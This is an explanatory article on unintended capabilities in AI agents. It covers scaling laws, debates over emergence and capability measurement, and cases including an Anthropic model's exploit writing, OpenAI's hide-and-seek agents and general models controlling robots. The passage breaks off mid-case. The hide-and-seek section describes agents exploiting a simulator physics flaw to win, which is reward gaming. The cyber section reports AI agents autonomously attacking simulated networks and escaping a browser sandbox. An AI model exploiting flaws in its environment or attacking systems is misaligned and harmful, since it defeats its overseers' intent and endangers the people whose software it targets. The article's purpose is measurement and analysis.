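# Unintended capabilities in AI agents and whether they can be predicted

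## What an unintended capability is

An unintended capability is a skill that an AI system has but that its developers did not aim to train. A much-studied early case is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in a very large body of text, yet it could add three-digit numbers, getting about four sums in five right. Unintended capabilities matter more in practice now because companies build language models into agents, systems that act over many steps, usually through tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can use an unintended skill to change files, accounts and other people's computers as well as to produce text.

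### How developers make an agent

An agent starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set at random at first. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers show the network text from across the internet and have it predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. A procedure called backpropagation then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

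Developers then post-train the network, first by fine-tuning it on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming, the check can be a set of tests that the code has to pass.

The last component is ordinary software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a "harness", which other writers call a scaffold. The scaffold assembles the prompts, passes the model's commands to tools, stores the results, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is over.

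Nobody writes the skills in by hand at any stage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in an explainer that programmers specify the algorithm that learns from data, but not how the network should reach a result. Developers choose the training signal and find out afterwards which skills it favoured. For example, if the training text contains "347 + 215 =", a network that can add will predict what comes next better than one that cannot, so the training signal favours addition even though nobody asked for it. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a reward for code that passes its tests favours any skill that helps code pass, which may include reading unfamiliar programs and spotting flaws in the tests.

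### Three meanings of "unintended"

People call a skill unintended when nobody targeted it in training, when nobody foresaw it, or when nobody wanted it. A skill can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. If a company trains a model only on everyday programming, correctly predicts that it will also learn to find security holes in software, and is glad when it does, the skill is untargeted but foreseen and wanted. If another company trains a model directly on finding holes, expects to fail, and is pleased to succeed, the skill is only unforeseen. A third company might train a model to find holes because repairing them requires it, get exactly what it planned, and still regret that attackers can use the same skill. That skill is targeted and foreseen, but unwanted in the hands of some users.

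A capability is unintended if developers did not target it in training, whether or not anyone expected or welcomed it. Researchers can check whether developers targeted a skill by examining the training data and rewards. To establish that developers foresaw it, they need a forecast recorded before the training run, and such records are much rarer.

It can also be unclear whether a capability was targeted. A skill can be untargeted even if the training data contains examples of it. Internet text contains plenty of worked sums, so GPT-3 had some practice at arithmetic, though nobody chose the text for that purpose. A developer who adds a lot of code to the training text to make the model better at programming has partly targeted every skill that programmers have.

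### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do with a good prompt, the right tools and enough attempts, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose among its capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as one reason to measure both.

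The two call for different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for capability, in which the chance of success at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Under this formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity such as risk aversion, they multiply two curves of this kind, one rising and one falling. Success is then likely only while θ, which now measures the propensity, lies between a lower and an upper limit, so an agent that is too reckless or too timid is likely to fail. In their example of a capable system with a bad propensity, a system that assigns staff to jobs may be able to find the best allocation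 but still produce poor ones because it is biased about age or gender.

Testers can observe only a system's behaviour. Success at a task shows that the system has the skill, but failure doesn't show that it lacks the skill, because a poor prompt, a missing tool or a tendency to act otherwise may have kept the skill from showing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it). CSET warns that evaluations can generally establish only that a capability is present, not that it is absent.

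The number of attempts matters as well. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.25, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 0.94. If p is 0.01, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 0.63. A skill that looks absent to a tester who tries once may therefore be usable by someone who can try many times.

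In practice nobody knows p, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives a figure that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the usual remedy. The tester runs n attempts, at least as many as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. For 50 passes in 200 attempts and k = 10 the correction is tiny, 0.948 against 0.944, but it grows when attempts are few.

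### Loss and the basic scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10.

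Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies roughly 300 billion tokens by this rule.

A simple formula, a scaling law, connects the two quantities. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses it in this form, apart from the choice of letters:

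L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses because text is never wholly predictable. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. A sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part to about 89% of its previous size. On logarithmic axes, L − E falls along a straight line as C increases, and a developer can extend the line to predict the loss of a model that has not been trained yet.

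The formula presupposes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) worked out the division from over 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that each doubling of model size calls for a doubling of the training text. The fuller law from that work has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

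L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation. Since compute C is roughly proportional to N times D, one can write D in terms of C and N and find the N that minimizes loss. The fitted exponents p and q are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. N and D then both grow as the square root of C, and the fuller law reduces to the simple one, with α about half of p.

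All of this concerns loss, which is averaged over the whole text. The formula has no term for any particular task, such as addition.

### From few-shot learning to "emergent abilities"

Before GPT-3, people usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and left the parameters unchanged. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and hypothesized that the ability to learn from a prompt would grow strongly with scale. This was plausible because loss was known to fall smoothly with scale, and learning from a prompt draws on many skills stored in the parameters. The ability did grow with scale. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with examples in the prompt rose faster with model size than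 scores without them. Few-shot learning was therefore untargeted, foreseen at least in outline, and very much wanted. However, the hypothesis did not specify which tasks would work. The largest model could unscramble words and do arithmetic, but it still struggled with some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, presents this unevenness as a general pattern. Loss follows its scaling law so closely that developers can plan investments in large models around it, while specific skills can appear with little warning. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right; the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%,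 every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict day by day than as a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. The analogy explains how the two patterns can coexist, but not why addition improved at the model size it did, and they acknowledge that it is unclear when and why such jumps happen. The largest GPT-3 model is also thirteen times the size of the next largest, with none in between, so we can't tell from the figures whether performance jumped abruptly or rose quickly but continuously.

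The other source of surprise in models is unrelated to their growth. Because a model accepts any input, a skill can stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic.

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which named the kind of surprise that comes with model growth. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. In arithmetic, GPT-3 crossed the threshold at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA only at about 10^23. Chain-of-thought prompting,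 which leads the model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 FLOP.

An instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a given sentence. GPT-3 scored no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored better than chance, so a different kind of model had not been necessary.

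The thresholds deserve less weight. The threshold for arithmetic differs about fivefold between GPT-3 and LaMDA, so it depends on the model as well as the skill, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it. They also concede that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady improvement, and later critics went further, arguing that the jumps are artefacts of the metric. CSET notes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both.

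### The older sense of emergence

Long before language models, researchers studying complex systems used "emergence" to describe a whole whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, such as an ant colony or a market price. A car is not emergent in this sense, because engineers can explain it part by part. CSET argues that, by this standard, every ability a neural network attains is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. This is a fair account of why developers have to test a model to learn what it can do. But it doesn't distinguish intended abilities from unintended ones, since the politeness a company deliberately trains into its chatbot is as emergent as an ability to add that nobody asked for.

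Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want a stricter test of emergence. AI researchers, they observe, use the word both for sudden jumps and for abilities without explicit training, and they think neither use has much to do with emergence proper. Complexity science requires a new and simpler description that still predicts the system, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. The change need not be abrupt. For a language model, the evidence would have to be a compact mechanism inside the network that accounts for the skill. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues remain untested against it.

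None of these definitions refers to what the developer intended, and both intended and unintended skills can improve either suddenly or smoothly over years. Calling a skill emergent therefore leaves most of the practical questions open. One is how to find a skill that nobody aimed for, given that a model accepts any input and failing a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Others are what in the data, the rewards or the scaffold produced the skill, and whether anyone could have forecast it before the model existed, using smaller models, past trends or theory.

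## Exploit writing in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and withheld it from the public because it was so good at attacking software. Only selected companies and open-source developers got access, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own software first. On the same day Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This claim is easier than most to study because Anthropic had run one of the tests on an earlier model only weeks before.

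Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one to do something the software should prevent, such as running the attacker's own code.

### The Firefox test

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks in early 2026. To test whether the model could also exploit them, Anthropic gave it the vulnerabilities and asked for an attack that would read and write a file on the target machine. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, which cost about $4,000, and got two working exploits.

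Anthropic later turned this into a fixed benchmark, described in the Mythos Preview system card (the technical document published with the model). The model is given the browser's JavaScript engine and 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147. It gets five attempts per category, 250 in all. To succeed, it must copy a secret file, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 attempts (72%). In 29 more it gained control of the processor's registers, a partial success. In the card's chart, Opus 4.6 succeeded fully in 0.8% of attempts and at least partly in about 15%.

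Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the attempt had started from. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, against one for Opus 4.6. The ratio of 181 to 2 therefore mostly measures how reliably each model could exploit a flaw once it had picked a good one, since the range of flaws the models could exploit grew much less.

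Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better when Anthropic's testers removed the two best flaws from the test. After reading a few transcripts, they suspected that the model had recognised those two flaws as the most promising, spent its effort on them and failed. Without them, it explored further and found flaws it could use. Its score on the full test had therefore understated its ability, and no one could have learned why from the score alone.

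The test environment also left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after breaking in, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary copy of Firefox on its own. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got past a browser's sandbox in a separate case, but they withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

### Other before-and-after tests

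Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash the models can cause. The grades range from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar results.

| Severity | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
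|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor crashes a little more than doubled, while the most serious kind, tier 5, went from none to ten. The older models may still have had a very small ability to reach tier 5 that a single run did not detect, since a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so at each entry point would score zero in about half of runs.

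*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on two further benchmarks, which outside academics built and which appeared after the announcement. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, has 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and leaves V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of them. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard scaffold, although one did so on two flaws with a scaffold of its own. ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, has 898 repaired flaws, a two-hour limit and most defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. If attacks through a flaw other than the intended one also count, the figures are 226 and 36.

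Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team then checked the results and transcripts for that benchmark. Models may also recall exploits from their training data, since exploits for repaired flaws are often public. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs in a few tests on old Linux flaws. A third benchmark, SCONE-bench, avoids this problem by using 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that became known only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next best model, a clear lead but far smaller than its tenfold lead on ExploitGym.

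### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first government tester to report results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

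AISI also tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, about a third more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Opus 4.6, so the gap between the models looks much smaller when measured by steps than by finished attacks. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems.

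AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved further into its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

These networks are easier targets than most real ones. Nobody defends them, the agent starts with a foothold inside, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. However, the results may understate what the model can do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress when it reached the cap. They support AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but they don't show how it would do against good defences.

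### How far off trend the jump was

AI models were improving quickly at these tasks anyway, so part of the gap between two Anthropic models is ordinary progress. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to separate that part from the rest. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of Epoch AI's capability index, a single score inferred from results on tests of differing difficulty. It then compares each model's score with a straight line through the scores of models since early 2025.

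Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have been expected in about November 2026, but it arrived in April. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both intervals exclude zero, so both models probably beat the trend. The intervals also overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

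Much of the estimated jump comes from a few hard tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and SCONE-bench. This is partly unavoidable, because a test on which every model scores near the maximum can't show which is better. Mythos Preview, for example, solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, an older benchmark of hacking puzzles. Epoch AI also had to estimate what share of ExploitGym tasks were possible. It settled on 65%, and found that any estimate of 50% or more gave nearly the same results.

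Results also depend on which checkpoint was tested. Some early comparisons rated Mythos Preview as equal to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to tests of an early internal version, which did perform at about that level. The version that Project Glasswing's members received in April was much stronger.

AISI measures the trend differently. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure precisely by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of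 a faster one.

Evidence from later models only partly settles whether Mythos Preview reflected a one-time step or a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which fits a one-time step better. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, matched or outperformed Mythos 5 on all the cyber tests that Anthropic reports in its system card.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

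The evidence for a jump is mostly about exploits, because most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test exploit writing. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker, and a good deal of evidence suggests that earlier models were already strong at it.

Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must reproduce known flaws from descriptions, the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. This gain is much smaller than the one in exploit writing, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are now close to the highest score CyberGym allows.

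At 21 large organisations, reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the search used much more computing than before. Nobody ran an older model on the same budget, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws.

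AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding flaws, made the best-known case that other models could have found the flaws Anthropic showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, where one small model worked out the full problem and another declared the code sound.

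*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that giving a model the right function removes most of the search, and that the models also got hints about what kind of flaw to look for. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. All six flagged the flawed code every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three flagged it on every run. If a model flags the code whether or not the flaw is there, the result carries no information, so "eight out of eight" is weaker evidence than it first appears.

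AISLE's *System Over Model* has since reported that small models in a simple scaffold, scanning code without being told where to look, repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw and also found new ones. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher outside AISLE reports replicating such finds with commercial models and an open-source scaffold, and credits the scaffold more than the model. These results make it likely that useful flaw-finding did not begin with Mythos Preview, but they don't establish that small models find as many flaws for the same money or with as few false alarms.

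Curl, a program for transferring data, provided a realistic test of Mythos Preview. It has about 176,000 lines of code and billions of installations, and its developers had already made 200 to 300 fixes after scanning it with several AI tools. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, a scan with Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The lead developer concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he also thinks that all modern AI models are now good at finding flaws.

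Epoch AI infers that earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but the inference rests on one scan of one exceptionally well-checked program, after other tools had removed the easier bugs. The scan also provides no evidence about exploit writing, because nobody asked the model to write any exploits. Fort, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that Mythos Preview is ahead of other models at constructing exploits, but expects the gap to narrow if small models are given proper tools.

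### What "not explicitly trained" excludes

Anthropic has treated finding security flaws and exploiting them differently in training. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls Claude's security skills by-products of building a generally useful assistant. It adds that the company no longer wanted to rely on general progress and had assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, repairing them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

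Anthropic therefore trained Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws but not to write advanced exploits. Its brief statement about Mythos Preview doesn't specify whether that model had similar defensive training. If it did, the statement would be hard to defend for flaw-finding but could still be true of exploits.

"Not explicitly trained" most naturally means that Anthropic gave no reward for producing a working exploit. The model could still have had a lot of closely related practice. Its references to walkthroughs suggest that its pretraining text included published accounts of exploits. Reinforcement learning on programming also rewards a model for tracing exactly how a program goes wrong, which exploit writers have to do too. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Exploit writing is therefore much closer to the developer's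 aims here than arithmetic was in GPT-3. One could fairly call it a side effect, and not an especially mysterious one, of training a model to program very well.

Outsiders can check what the model does, as AISI and ExploitBench have, but they can't check why it can do it without the training data and rewards, which Anthropic has not published. There is some indirect support for the company's explanation that the exploit skill came from general gains. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own index of general ability, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, began rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the bend. Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research, and it shared further details only with external reviewers. The faster rise fits the company's explanation, but the index would look much the same if targeted security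 training had coincided with a broad improvement.

If the early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5 at writing exploits and the April checkpoint was much better, whatever Anthropic did between them accounts for a large part of the jump. A description of that stage of training would do more to explain the jump than any further benchmark.

### Whether Anthropic foresaw it

In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 could find Firefox flaws but rarely exploit them, Anthropic wrote that the gap between the two skills was unlikely to last very long. This came true within about a month. But the prediction gave no date or number, and it probably came too late to count as a forecast of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of testing before 7 April, so the model must have been largely trained when Anthropic published the prediction, and some people there may already have seen early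 results.

The October 2025 document is a better candidate because it came earlier. Anthropic warned in it that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity and that progress could become quite fast. The warning anticipated the direction of progress, but it was consistent with a jump of either two months or twenty. AISI's internal estimate from February 2026 did include a number, but the model exceeded it.

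## Other skills that appeared without being aimed at

An older OpenAI experiment is much easier to check than Mythos Preview, because its whole training signal can be described in a few sentences and its code is public.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes agents that learned to use tools without any reward for doing so. The agents were neural networks that started with random parameters and learned only by playing hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated world, over hundreds of millions of games.

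One to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team couldn't move it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers had to stand still and nobody scored. At every step after that, hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

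Because one team's gain was the other's loss, any strategy that worked well took away most of the opposing team's reward and gave that team a new problem to solve.

| Games played | New strategy | Problem for the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Early on | Seekers chase, hiders run | Hiders can't stay out of sight in the open |
| About 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | Seekers can't see inside |
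| About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb over | Walls no longer protect the hiders |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter | Locking the ramps is no longer enough |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | Seekers have nothing left to ride |

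No one showed the agents any of these strategies. Their actions were partly random, so a seeker occasionally ended up on a ramp beside a shelter and saw over the wall. This earned more reward than usual, and training made the actions that led there more likely.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. The seekers then learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and travel on it. This wouldn't work with a real box, but the simulator applied an agent's movement force to its body even when it wasn't standing on the floor, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. In other versions of the game, hiders got rid of ramps by forcing them out through the outer walls, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air.

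The evidence that nobody aimed at these skills is about as good as it can be, since anyone can read the reward. However, the researchers supplied the boxes, ramps and locks, and they ran the experiment to see whether competition would lead to tool use. They hoped, at least in general terms, that agents would build shelters and use ramps, but they neither rewarded nor expected box riding. The skills carried over only partly to other problems. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and did better than agents without that experience on only three of five new tasks.

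### Protein design

It is much harder to show that a language model's skill was unintended, because its training text covers nearly everything people write about. In several cases from late 2026, general models did work that specialised models had previously done.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To design a protein that binds to a target, you have to find a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that folds into that shape. Biologists usually do this with models such as RFdiffusion that are trained on known proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one example, the model proposed how two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids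 that would support the contact.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for every target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so this round mainly tested the protein shapes GPT-6.2 designed.

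In a second round, the models rewrote sequences for existing structures. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% bound their targets, as did 66% of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies. This is probably an easier problem, since it starts from proteins that already work. On MotifBench, a computational test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

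OpenAI calls the ability "intrinsic", meaning that the model can generate a design without calling a specialised biology model. The term doesn't indicate what was in the training data. In an earlier project with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function. OpenAI therefore had suitable data and a reason to use it again.

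SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's previous flagship model in mid-2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model already excelled at carrying out protein design workflows. Protein design is good evidence that general models can do specialists' work, but only weak evidence of an unintended capability, because OpenAI may well have trained for it.

### Control of robots

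The evidence is better for robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes earlier attempts to control robots with language models. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the robot. A year later, Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the movements itself. Anthropic found that the models it tested, which lacked such training, mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained controller.

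OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted it mainly for using computers, with launch-page examples of filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. The following week, a member of OpenAI's robotics staff connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were impressive by the fifth attempt. Other people soon posted their own demonstrations, and Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

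In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

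A good score can also depend on help from other software and on how many steps the model is allowed. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but with pretrained controllers for the robot's body. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra did worse when it set joint angles than when it specified where the hand should go. With ten times the usual number of steps, its success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could notice failures and try again. It had much less opportunity to recover from failures on eight real robot set-ups, because a real robot can break things and its surroundings keep changing while the model decides what to do.

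The best evidence that OpenAI wasn't training Astra for robots is that it planned to reach robotics through video models such as Sora, which have to represent how objects move. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the company's researchers began the year with that expectation. They then found that general models could control robots directly, and OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into other teams.

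However, OpenAI had employed a robotics team since 2024, and it has not published Astra's training data, which may have included some robot data. Training for computer use is also close to the skill that appeared, since in both cases the model looks at an image, picks a position, acts, and looks again to see what happened. The argument from OpenAI's plans applies only to the September model, because by the time Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI knew about the skill and had good reason to improve it on purpose.

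The change was abrupt for the field. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, estimates that relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the preceding year. Performance on precision tasks had not measurably improved during that year, so anyone extending the trend would have expected very little improvement.

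### Historical ciphers

Also in the autumn of 2026, people began using general models to solve ciphers that experts had failed to solve for centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter written in code on Napoleon's orders.

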